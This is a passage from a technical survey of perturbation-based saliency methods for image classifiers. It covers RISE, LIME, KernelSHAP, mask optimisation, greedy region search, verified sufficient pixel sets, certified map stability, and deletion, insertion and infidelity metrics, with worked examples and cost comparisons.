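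A second run with new masks should reproduce the averages, apart from noise. This is a weak check, since a RISE map doesn't predict the score of any particular altered image. The averages also come from images that are about half black, which are probably unlike anything in the training data.

### LIME

LIME produces a map that does make predictions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, draw random on-off patterns $z$ with one entry per superpixel, grey out the ones that are off, and run the classifier. They then fit a linear model $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$ to the scores by minimising

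$$\sum_k \pi(z_k)\,\big(f_c(x_{z_k}) - g(z_k)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,\,x_z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The distance $D$ measures how far the altered image is from the original, so patterns that leave most of the image intact count for more. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly a pattern's influence falls as $D$ grows. The weights $w_i$ form the map. To keep it readable, LIME gives nonzero weights to only a limited number of superpixels, ten in the LIME paper's example with photographs. When Petsiuk and colleagues ran LIME for comparison, they used 1,000 samples, the number set in its code.

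Because $g$ predicts scores, a user can test it by drawing new on-off patterns, running the classifier on them and comparing its scores with $g$'s predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well $g$ fits the sampled patterns and showing the user the result, but LIME used those same patterns to fit $g$, so the estimate is too favourable. A linear model with 50 weights, fitted to pure noise, explains about half of the variance in 100 scores and about 5% of the variance in 1,000. Testing on fresh patterns avoids this problem and takes a few hundred extra passes through the classifier.

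For the either-eye classifier, with all patterns weighted equally, the best linear model is $0.25 + 0.5\,z_{\text{left}} + 0.5\,z_{\text{right}}$. It predicts 1.25 for the whole face, where the true score is 1, and explains two thirds of the variance. From that fraction, a user could tell that the score is not a simple sum of contributions, but not which regions interact.

A good fit also holds only for the kind of alteration that LIME tried. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out some superpixels doesn't change the tone of the others, so no set of weights can show that the model relies on tone.

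### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values divide the class score among the regions. Suppose the regions join an empty image one after another. Each time, record how much the class score rises when region $i$ arrives, and average this over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq U \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The exact calculation needs the score of every set. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), estimates the values with a regression much like LIME's but with different weights:

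$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

These weights favour sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 50 regions, the 50 sets that keep a single region together have about 13 times the weight of all the sets that keep 25. LIME's weights favour only the nearly full sets. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that switching between the two weightings significantly changes how the map divides non-linear effects among the inputs.

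*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) stresses that the regression returns the exact Shapley values only if it includes every set, and otherwise approximates them. The regression usually needs fewer model runs than averaging over randomly drawn orders. The standard SHAP software defaults to 2,048 sets plus two for each region, or about 2,150 model runs for 50 regions.

Shapley values have a sum rule like the one for Integrated Gradients:

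$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(U) - v(\varnothing).$$

If Integrated Gradients fails its sum check, it took too few steps. The same check can't show whether KernelSHAP used too few samples. KernelSHAP's formula gives the empty and the full set infinite weight, so the software imposes their scores as hard constraints, as Sarpong and Commey describe. A run with 60 samples therefore passes the check as exactly as one with 60,000. Averaging over random orders also passes with any number of samples, because the score changes along each order add up to the full difference. The check can still reveal a programming error in either method.

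Sampling gives KernelSHAP a small bias as well as noise, and the bias is hard to analyse. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) presents an unbiased version whose errors are easier to calculate.

### What one number per region leaves out

The table shows the value each method would give to one eye without sampling error, and the number of passes in a typical run on a photograph.

| Method | Typical forward passes | Either eye is enough | Both eyes are needed |
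|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sliding square | 442 | 0 | 1 |
| RISE, eye minus background | 4,000 to 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LIME, patterns weighted equally | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values (KernelSHAP) | about 2,150 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

RISE, LIME and Shapley values cannot distinguish the two classifiers, even though covering one eye would change nothing for one classifier and reverse the decision of the other. Every value is correct by its own definition, but one number per region cannot represent joint effects, and 50 regions already form 1,225 pairs. Occlusion does distinguish the two classifiers, but when one eye can substitute for the other, it scores each eye the same as a patch of wall.

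LIME's result also depends on the width $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, only the original image and those with a single missing region keep any weight in the fit, and LIME's coefficients approach the occlusion values. Changing $\sigma$ therefore changes what the map measures, though a user may think it only affects precision.

In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) object to importance rankings because a region may matter only when another is present, and because a ranking does not show how much of the image one would have to remove to change the decision.

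### Noise between runs

RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP draw their masks at random, so two runs on the same image give different maps. The error of an average over $N$ independent samples is

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $s$ is the spread of the individual samples. Halving the error takes four times as many passes, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

RISE maps contain some noise even when no pixel affects the classifier's output. If a classifier returns 0.8 for every image, its map should be flat, but the formula divides by the expected number of masks that show each pixel, and the actual number varies. With 4,000 masks, and ignoring their smooth edges, the values scatter around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.013. Reducing this to 0.006 takes 16,000 masks. Dividing by the actual number instead would remove this part of the error without extra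 masks. Software usually stretches the map to the full colour scale, which makes the scatter look like a pattern.

Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE three times on ResNet-50, and the deletion AUC, averaged over the ImageNet validation images, had a standard deviation of 0.0005 across the runs. An average over thousands of images can be this repeatable even when a single map is not. Petsiuk and colleagues report that some individual maps are noisy, especially when the objects in a picture differ in size.

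In LIME and KernelSHAP, the noise comes instead from whatever a linear model cannot fit, so the images with the strongest interactions between regions tend to have the noisiest maps. If the class score were exactly a sum of one contribution per region, $n + 1$ well-chosen patterns would determine all the weights without error. LIME's weighting of the samples makes the noise worse. If a tenth of its 1,000 samples carry nearly all the weight, the map is as noisy as one from 100 samples, or about three times noisier than one from 1,000 equally weighted samples.

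Users can get the same map every time by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. This only hides the error, which repeats in every run.

*A Faithful and Stable Explanation Method for Image Classification* (2025) presents SCLIME, which is designed to make LIME more repeatable by changing how it alters images. SCLIME replaces superpixels with semantic concepts extracted without labelled data, then uses rejection sampling, which draws candidates and discards unsuitable ones, to obtain altered images close to the original. It did better than LIME on every measure in the paper, including stability and fidelity. Sampling close to the original makes sense, since LIME spends many passes on images that have little effect on the explanation. The concepts make the comparison harder to interpret, because a map with a few large parts has fewer values to estimate and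 less detail to get wrong.

### Optimised masks

Instead of scoring regions, a method can look for one mask that has a stated effect. Fong and Vedaldi introduced this approach in 2017. Let $m$ hold a number between 0 (replaced) and 1 (kept) for each pixel, and let $r$ be the replacement image. Leaving out a term that keeps the mask smooth, they minimise

$$f_c\big(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot r\big) + \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i),$$

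which means lowering the class score while removing as little as possible. Gradient descent adjusts the mask, and each step takes a forward and a backward pass on an altered image. A few hundred steps are typical.

The opposite goal is to keep as little as possible while preserving the output. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, do this with a method called SEAMS. They minimise

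$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g(A(\tilde x)) - g(x) \big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\alpha,$$

where $g$ is the output to preserve, such as the class probability, and $\alpha$ limits the average value of the mask. The altered image $\tilde x$ contains the kept pixels on top of a mixture of two replacements, a heavily blurred copy of the picture and a copy that random rotations, swirls and colour changes have distorted. The distorted copy stops the optimiser from relying on leftover colours and textures. The function $A$ applies random crops, rotations and colour changes to the result, so the mask has to work for more than one exact arrangement of pixels.

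For their main comparison, Trędowicz and colleagues optimised three masks per image and took the median at each pixel. Each mask took 500 steps with four distorted copies per step, so each image needed 6,000 forward and 6,000 backward passes. This takes about as much computation as 18,000 forward passes, more than twice as much as RISE with 8,000 masks.

A mask of this kind is easy to check by applying it to the image and reading the classifier's score for the class, but the score depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. In the SEAMS results for a small vision transformer, masks for ten images kept less than 2% of the pixels on average. The mean class probability was 0.93 when a blurred copy of the image filled the rest and 0.68 when grey did. Switching from blur to grey lowered the probability from 0.93 to 0.34 for an image of a spaniel, and from 1.00 to 0.26 for one of a coucal,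 a type of bird. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the masks partly rely on the coarse layout that the blur leaves visible, and that each mask is sufficient only together with its replacement. The mask therefore deserves credit only for the difference between its score with blur and the score of the fully blurred image.

Even with a fixed replacement, many different masks may pass the check. Masks from runs with different random seeds correlated at 0.84, but when each pixel was rounded to kept or removed, their overlap was only 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, the mask tends to keep only one or a few of them, because one is enough for the class. The classifier may still have used the others, since the check confirms only that the kept pixels are enough, not that they are necessary.

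### Greedy region search

Greedy search starts with an empty set, tries adding each remaining region, keeps the one that gives the highest score, and repeats. The order in which it adds regions gives their ranking, which becomes the saliency map.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, score a set $S$ with a sum of four terms:

$$F(S) = s_{\text{conf}} + s_{\text{eff}} + s_{\text{cons}} + s_{\text{colla}}.$$

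The consistency term $s_{\text{cons}}$ is high if the kept regions give the network nearly the same internal features as the target, and the collaboration term $s_{\text{colla}}$ is high if the rest of the image does not. The confidence term comes from a network trained to estimate its own uncertainty. The effectiveness term rewards regions whose features differ from one another, which has little to do with the decision, so a region can rank high partly because it adds variety. Chen and colleagues also form their regions by grouping patches that rank similarly in an existing saliency map, so the result depends on that map too.

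Later versions often use only a keep score and a remove score:

$$F(S) = v(S) + 1 - v(U \setminus S).$$

The both-eyes classifier shows why the remove score helps. With the keep score alone, no single region scores above zero, so the first choice is arbitrary. Adding the remove score gives either eye a score of 1 from the start, because hiding one eye is enough to change the decision.

The cost follows from the procedure. The first step scores $n$ candidates, the next $n-1$, and so on down to 1:

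$$n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

For 64 regions, this makes 2,080 candidates. Scoring them takes one forward pass each, or 4,160 passes in total if the search also scores each candidate's complement. Doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the number of passes. The 196 patches of a common vision transformer would need 19,306 passes, or 38,612 with complements.

A user can check any point in the ranking by keeping the first $k$ regions and running the classifier. The search already does this as it builds the ranking, so a later test that restores the regions in the same order with the same replacement mostly repeats the search's measurements.

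Vermeire and Martens's method, SEDC, searches in the opposite direction, removing segments until the predicted class changes. In one example, removing a few segments changes the prediction from "warplane" to "wing". One forward pass is enough to confirm this change, but showing that no smaller part of the set would also change the class requires testing every subset.

### How good is the greedy order?

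If adding a region never lowers the score, and raises it less the more regions are already there (diminishing returns), a classical theorem guarantees that the first $k$ regions of a greedy search reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for $k$ regions. Chen and colleagues argued in 2024 that their score meets these conditions, provided that each added region contributes to the interpretation. That is a strong assumption. For the both-eyes classifier, the second eye raises the keep score only once the first is there, so returns increase. In a 2025 successor, also titled *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues no longer assume diminishing returns. They also build the order from both ends, which made the search 1.6 times faster.

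Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, proved that the combination of keep and remove scores cannot have diminishing returns except in a trivial case. A short argument shows why. Adding the formula for $S$ to the formula for its complement gives

$$F(S) + F(U \setminus S) = 2.$$

If $F$ had diminishing returns, then $F$ applied to the complement of $S$ would too. That function equals $2 - F(S)$, so $F$ would also have increasing returns. Both can hold only if each region adds the same amount regardless of which others are included, in which case there are no interactions and no need for a search. The 63% guarantee therefore does not apply to greedy search here, although greedy search may still work well.

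PhaseWin itself reduces the cost by not rescoring every region at every step. It works in phases:

1. Score all remaining regions once and accept the best one. Its gain becomes the reference for the phase.
2. Put regions whose gain is a large enough fraction of the reference into a pool, postpone the middling ones to the next phase, and drop those with almost no gain.
3. Sort the pool by the gains already measured, and rescore only some of the regions in a window at the top, 16 wide for an image with 50 regions. Accept or postpone each one.
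4. Start a new phase when the rescored gains fall too far below the reference.

If the number of phases does not grow with the number of regions, the total number of passes grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^2$. Gu and colleagues expect this when the evidence falls into a few blocks, such as parts of an object, and the first region from each block brings most of that block's gain. On the model CLIP ViT-L/14 with 50 regions, PhaseWin needed 872 passes on average, compared with 1,736 for greedy search, and its faithfulness scores were slightly lower. Step 2 may drop a region that is useless now but would become valuable once another has joined, so Gu and colleagues set the limit for dropping regions very low.

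Even the full greedy search can miss the best small set. Suppose region A scores 0.5 alone, and B and C score 0.1 each. Adding either B or C to A gives 0.6, but B and C together score 0.9. Greedy search takes A first, so it can reach only 0.6 with two regions. Gu, Wang and colleagues raise this objection in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026). They sample whole sets of a fixed size instead of adding regions one at a time, and this sampling can also give greedy search a better starting point.

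### Networks trained to predict Shapley values

Another way to save passes is to train a second network to produce the map. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an explainer network that takes an image and returns a value $\phi_i(x)$ for every region. Training minimises the error that KernelSHAP minimises for a single image, averaged over many images and random sets:

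$$\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x)\Big)^2.$$

After that, a new image needs only one pass through the explainer. Covert, Kim and Lee adapted the approach to vision transformers in 2022. HarsanyiNet builds the calculation into the classifier, which then produces its own Shapley values in a single pass. It requires a special architecture, so it cannot explain an existing network, and the 2025 paper *Less is More* notes that it does not scale well.

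FastSHAP reduces the number of passes from thousands to one, and the map no longer varies between runs. But the explainer predicts its values from what it learned on other images, without testing how the classifier responds to altered copies of the new one. If the new image differs from the training data, the values may be wrong without any warning. The sum rule doesn't reveal these errors, because FastSHAP can enforce it by spreading any gap equally over the regions. To find out whether a particular map is accurate, a user has to run the classifier on masked copies of that image, which requires the passes that the explainer was meant to avoid.

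## Can an explanation come with a proof?

The slower methods test only a limited number of altered images, whereas a proof can cover every alteration within a stated range at once. Most work of this kind proves that a set of pixels is sufficient for the decision. A set $S$ is provably sufficient if, with its pixels fixed, no change to the other pixels within the range alters the predicted class:

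$$\arg\max_j f_j(x') = \arg\max_j f_j(x) \quad \text{whenever } x'_S = x_S \text{ and } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any input number. The set works as a saliency map with only two values, inside and outside.

### Freeing one pixel at a time

Checking such a claim takes a network verifier, a program that computes what a network can output over a range of inputs. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give the example of a network with three inputs and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), the second class wins by 46 to 15. They fix the second and third inputs and let the first vary from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron computes $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying such intervals through to the output shows that the first class scores between 15 and 22 and the second between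 46 and 55. The second class therefore wins for every value of the first input in that range, so the other two inputs are sufficient.

Interval arithmetic can produce bounds that are too wide. If $x$ runs from 0 to 1, it gives $x - x$ a range from −1 to 1 instead of 0, because it treats the two terms as unrelated. A verifier that uses these bounds never approves an insufficient set, but it may fail to approve a sufficient one. Exact verification is possible for ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-complete, so the time required can increase very quickly as the network grows.

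The basic algorithm starts with every pixel fixed:

1. Pick a pixel and ask the verifier whether the decision could change if this pixel varied along with those already free.
2. If it could not, free the pixel for good. Otherwise keep it fixed.
3. Go on to the next pixel until each has had its turn.

One pass is enough, because if freeing a pixel could change the decision early on, it still could later, when even more pixels vary. With an exact verifier, the result is minimal, so freeing any one of the pixels still fixed could change the decision, but it may not be the smallest possible set. Suppose pixel A alone guarantees the decision, and so do B and C together. If the algorithm tries A first, it frees A, because B and C still guarantee the decision, and then it has to keep both. Bassan and colleagues therefore start with the pixels to which the output is least sensitive.

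Finding the smallest set is much harder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that, for $n$ inputs, even finding a set within a factor of nearly $\sqrt{n}$ of the smallest size belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete ones. This is a worst-case result, so the problem may be easier for particular networks.

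Even the basic algorithm is slow because it needs one query per pixel. On a small traffic-sign network with 1,024-pixel images, it took an average of 23,504 seconds per image, or about 23 seconds per query. At that rate, a 224-by-224 image, which has 50,176 pixels, would take 13 days, and each query would take far longer on a network such as ResNet-50.

### Shrinking the network

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the time by running most queries on a smaller network. The method merges neurons that have similar outputs over the range in question, such as sigmoid units that all output nearly 1, and replaces them with an interval that contains all their possible values. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output, so a set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

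An explanation can be sufficient for the original network even when the smaller network can't prove it. In the three-input example, the third input alone is sufficient, but a simplified merging of all three hidden neurons gives the two classes ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so the proof fails. Merging only two of the neurons gives 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap, so the proof succeeds. When the algorithm can't prove on the smaller network that a pixel can be freed, it takes an input on which the proof failed and runs the original network on it. If the decision changes, the pixel has to stay fixed. If not, the algorithm enlarges the smaller network and tries the proof again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% each time.

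The experiments used three small networks with at most two convolutional layers each. The table compares the average time per image with that of Anchors and SIS, two heuristic methods that look for sufficient sets by testing sampled alterations. The percentages show how often their sets were provably sufficient.

| Method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
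|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, original network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Verifier, shrunken network | 122 s | 1,180 s | 10,235 s |
| Anchors | 0.6 s (25%) | 1.2 s (3%) | 0.1 s (17%) |
| SIS | 323 s (22%) | 554 s (0%) | 95 s (6%) |

Users can also stop the algorithm early, since the set is sufficient at every stage. After 100 seconds per digit, the shrinking method had reduced the set to an average of 204 of the 784 pixels, and the basic algorithm to 409.

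At most 25% of the heuristic methods' sets were verified as sufficient, and SIS was even slower than the verifier on the digits. The real figures may be higher, because a set can be sufficient even when a verifier cannot prove it.

The proofs also cover only tiny changes. Each pixel could vary by 0.01 on the digits and traffic signs, and by 0.001 on CIFAR-10, where the network was not very robust. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an image file stores it in steps of 1/255. A range of 0.01 then lets each pixel move at most two steps up or down. A range of 0.001 is less than one step, so each CIFAR-10 proof covers no image file other than the original.

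Because the range is so small, the proof shows only that pixels outside the set can all vary slightly without changing the decision. Such a pixel may still matter a great deal, because blacking it out is a far larger change. If no change within the range alters the decision, the algorithm frees every pixel and the map is blank, however strongly the decision depends on the object in the picture. The proof also covers only one exact set of weights, so anyone who retrains or compresses the network needs a new proof.

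### Networks trained to output a sufficient set

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training the classifier to output a set along with its prediction. A second output gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the pixels at 0.5 or above form the set. During training, the network runs a second time on a copy of the image in which the other pixels have changed. The training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{faith}} + \xi\,L_{\text{card}},$$

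where the first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises a different prediction on the changed copy, and the third penalises large sets. An adversarial attack, which follows the gradient to find harmful changes, alters the other pixels by up to 0.12.

With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the sets covered 0.46% of the image, and each took about a ten-thousandth of a second to produce. The classifier's accuracy fell by 4.7%. The attack failed to change the decision for 81% of the test images, which doesn't prove that their sets were sufficient. For the other 19%, it showed that the set was insufficient.

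The same attack failed against 97.5% of the sets that Anchors found for digits, although the verifier had approved only 25% of such sets for a range twelve times narrower. The two experiments used different networks, but their methods also err in opposite directions. An attack can overestimate the share of sets that hold because it can miss a harmful change, while a verifier can underestimate it by failing to find a proof. For any one network and range, the true share lies between the two estimates.

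As with the SEAMS masks, the results depend heavily on what fills the other pixels. For digits, 91% of the Anchors sets kept the decision when random values replaced the other pixels, but only 16% did when those pixels were black. When networks were trained to output their own sets, the sets needed to contain 1.4% of the image to withstand the attack and 24% to withstand black pixels.

### Sufficient and necessary pixels

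*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines three kinds of pixel set using only the classifier's outputs and a chosen replacement for pixels, such as black. A sufficient set keeps the predicted class when all other pixels are replaced. A necessary set changes the class when its own pixels are replaced. A complete set does both. In each case, no smaller set within it may meet the same condition.

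These definitions distinguish the two eye classifiers, which RISE, LIME and Shapley values could not. If either eye is enough for the classifier, each eye alone is a sufficient set, but only both eyes together are a necessary set. If the classifier needs both eyes, the sufficient set contains both, and each eye alone is a necessary set.

Kelly and Chockler proved that a sufficient set that has to keep the class for every possible content of the other pixels is the same as the provably sufficient set with an unlimited range. They proved that deciding whether a given set meets one of the definitions is co-NP-complete, and so intractable in the worst case. They also proved that a set that is sufficient under every partial masking shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. If the two sets shared no pixels, masking the necessary set would leave the sufficient set untouched, and the class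 would have to both change and stay the same.

None of this proves anything about the particular sets of pixels the program returns. The program ranks the pixels by an estimate of how much each contributed to the decision. It adds them in that order to a blank image while blacking them out in the original. It stops once the classifier assigns the original class to the first image with enough confidence and a different class to the second. This confirms the classes of those two masked images. The program does not check whether a smaller set would be enough, or whether the class would stay the same if the masked part had other contents.

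Such checks could fail. In one example, a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet50 to output "ladybug", but uncovering at most 20 more pixels of the same photograph changed the class to "eft", a young newt. In a picture of a washbasin, the model's confidence was only 0.04 on the sufficient set, compared with 0.6 on the whole image. Users can therefore set a minimum confidence.

The program takes about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50 and 16 on Swin-Tiny. Its sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image on average, compared with 14% for sets built from LIME's ranking. Sets built from Grad-CAM's ranking covered 5% on ResNet50 but 61% on Swin-Tiny. The program's ranking has an advantage in this comparison because it comes from the same kind of masking as the test.

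### Proofs about the last layer

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) obtains exact proofs in milliseconds by fixing values inside the network instead of pixels. The paper calls each number that enters the last layer a concept, whether or not it corresponds to anything a person would recognise. The class scores are linear in these numbers, and a sigmoid function keeps each number between 0 and 1, so the worst case can be found without a verifier. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by $2z_1 + z_2 - z_3$, and an image gives $z = (0.9,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$, for a lead of 2.1. If $z_2$ and $z_3$ may take any value from 0 to 1, the worst case is $z_2 = 0$ and $z_3 = 1$. The lead is then still 0.8, so fixing $z_1$ is sufficient to keep "cat" ahead of "dog".

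The result again depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to free the concepts. On a network that sorts pictures of cats, dogs and birds, the most careful order kept an average of 354 out of 512 concepts and took 331 milliseconds, while the fastest kept 434 and took 5 milliseconds. These sets contain 69% to 85% of all concepts, so they do not narrow down the explanation much.

The guarantee also covers only the concepts. To draw a heat map, Hoarau and colleagues trace the selected concepts back to the image with Integrated Gradients or with DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline image. Fixing the highlighted pixels guarantees nothing, although they may look like a proven explanation. In addition, the proof applies to a modified network, in which a single linear layer replaces the original final layers.

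### Certified stability of the map

A proof can also guarantee a limit on how much a saliency map changes when the image changes. The standard tool is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that a classifier's majority vote over noisy copies of an image stays the same for all images within a certain distance of the original. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) applies this to every pixel of a saliency map. Its method adds random noise to the image, computes a map, marks the top $K$ percent of pixels, and repeats these steps 100 times.

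Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy's map marks a given pixel. If someone changes the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by $\delta$, but the new cloud still overlaps the old one. The probability can therefore fall no lower than

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $p$ above 0.75, the probability stays above one half for every change up to a length of $0.15 \times 0.674$, or about 0.10. The method certifies consistently unmarked pixels in the same way and gives no verdict on the rest. Since it estimates $p$ from 100 samples, the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

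A length of 0.10 is a very small change. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a change of length 1 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A change of length 0.10 could alter about 650 of the image's 150,528 numbers by one level each. Brightening the whole photograph by one level, which nobody would notice, has a length of about 1.5, far outside the certified range.

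Anani and colleagues compared twelve methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images. Among maps computed at the input, RISE had the most certified pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network by rules that preserve its total, came second. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients had almost none. But at the last layer of ResNet-18, the gradient was among the most certified methods, because it produced nearly the same grid pattern every time. In a mosaic of four photographs, its certified pixels fell in the right photograph no more often than chance.

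The certificate covers the two-valued map computed from the noisy copies, which may differ from the method's ordinary map of the clean image. Certification also takes a lot of computation for slow methods. With 4,000 masks per map, certifying RISE on one image takes 400,000 forward passes.

### Certified decisions as patches return

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, use "stability" to mean stability of the classifier's decision rather than the saliency map. They keep only the highest-ranked patches of an image and ask whether the predicted class stays the same when they add back a few others. In one example, a quarter of the image was enough for a vision transformer to output "goldfish", but adding a single patch changed the class to "axolotl".

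To rule this out, they replace the classifier with its average over random masks, each of which keeps any given patch with probability $\lambda$. Returning one patch makes a difference only in the masks that keep it, so it can change the average probability of a class by at most $\lambda$. Returning $r$ patches can lower the leading class by at most $r\lambda$ and raise the runner-up by the same amount. If the two start at $p_1$ and $p_2$, the lead is safe as long as $r$ stays below

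$$\frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}.$$

The lead cannot exceed 1, so this limit is at most 2 patches for $\lambda = 0.25$ and 1 patch for $\lambda = 0.5$. A smaller $\lambda$ extends the guarantee but hides more of every image, which makes the averaged classifier less accurate. The guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier, not the original one.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) keep the original classifier and settle for a statistical guarantee. They divide each image into 196 patches and take the top 49 as the explanation. They draw 150 random sets of up to $r$ additional patches and measure how often the class stays the same when a set is added to the explanation. With 90% confidence, the measured share is within 10 percentage points of the true share, and the number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network.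 On ImageNet, explanations from LIME and SHAP kept the class more often than those from gradient-based methods, and all of these methods did better than random patches.

The estimate can be high even when adding back a single patch is enough to change the class. Suppose that one of the 147 patches outside the explanation changes the class whenever it is added back, and that no other patch does. For $r = 2$, only 1.4% of the possible additions contain that patch, so the explanation would score 98.6%.

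## How is faithfulness measured by removing parts of the image?

Proofs take a long time and mostly cover tiny changes, so researchers usually use a simpler test to compare saliency maps. They remove the regions each map ranks highest and check whether the class score falls. The result depends heavily on what replaces the removed regions.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues popularised two versions of the test when they introduced RISE in 2018. Deletion starts with the original image and removes the highest-ranked regions first. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first. Both tests plot the class score against the share of the image removed or restored, and measure the area under the curve (AUC). A good map has a low deletion AUC and a high insertion AUC.

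Suppose a map ranks four regions in the order A, B, C, D. The class score is 0.9 for the whole image and falls to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as the regions disappear in that order. With straight lines between the points, the deletion AUC is

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{0.9+0.5}{2}+\tfrac{0.5+0.3}{2}+\tfrac{0.3+0.2}{2}+\tfrac{0.2+0.1}{2}\right)=0.375.$$

For the opposite ranking, the scores are 0.9, 0.88, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The AUC is then 0.695, so the first map is better.

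The opposite run also gives the first map's insertion result, as long as both tests use the same replacement. Once D, C and B are gone, only A is left, so the score of 0.6 is the same score insertion would give after restoring A. The five scores in reverse are the insertion curve for the order A, B, C, D, and its AUC is 0.695. Because the two tests give the same scores, *READ* (2026), which studies saliency maps for video, doesn't report least-relevant-first deletion separately.

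Petsiuk and colleagues replaced the missing parts of the image differently in the insertion and deletion tests. For insertion, they restored regions onto a blurred copy of the image, because a plain background can create false evidence. An oval region on a grey canvas, for example, may look like a balloon to the classifier. Using the blurred copy gave every method a higher score. For deletion, they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. They wrote that deletion aims to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, which is an odd aim for a test of faithfulness because the classifier may not have relied on the region whose removal fools it.

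Other researchers use the same names for different tests. *FRInGe* (2026) uses a blurred replacement for both deletion and insertion. Trędowicz and colleagues report a deletion score computed by removing the least relevant pixels first, replacing them with the mean colour and stopping at 90%, so a higher score is better. A deletion score is hard to interpret without knowing the order in which pixels were removed and what replaced them.

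### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only a map's ranking. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also tests its values. The tester subtracts a random change $I$ from the image and compares the fall in the class score with the fall that the map $M$ predicts:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(M)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot M-(f_c(x)-f_c(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The tester chooses the distribution of $I$, and this choice largely determines which method wins. Yeh and colleagues proved which map has the lowest infidelity for several kinds of change:

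| Change to the image | Map with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| One pixel, by a tiny amount | Plain gradient |
| One pixel, set to zero | Occlusion, after multiplying by the pixel values |
| Random sets of pixels, drawn with KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley values, after multiplying by the pixel values |
| The whole image, to one fixed baseline | Any map that satisfies the sum rule, after multiplying by the change |

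The last kind of change tests only the total, so it can't show whether a map divides that total correctly. The sum check for Integrated Gradients has the same limitation.

Which of two maps has the lower infidelity can depend on what the tester removes. For the classifier that can recognise a face from either eye alone, occlusion gives each eye 0 and Shapley values give each eye 0.5. If the tester removes one eye at a time, the occlusion map predicts every result exactly and has an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley map has an infidelity of 0.25. If the tester removes the left eye alone, the right eye alone, or both eyes, each equally often, the same occlusion map has an infidelity of 0.33 and the same Shapley map has 0.17.

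For photographs, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches. Removing scattered pixels works poorly because the neighbouring pixels still contain most of the information. Infidelity also depends on the scale of the map, so doubling every value changes the predicted falls in score but not the deletion AUC. Heat maps that software has stretched to a fixed range therefore need rescaling before their infidelity is compared.

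### What the holes do to the classifier

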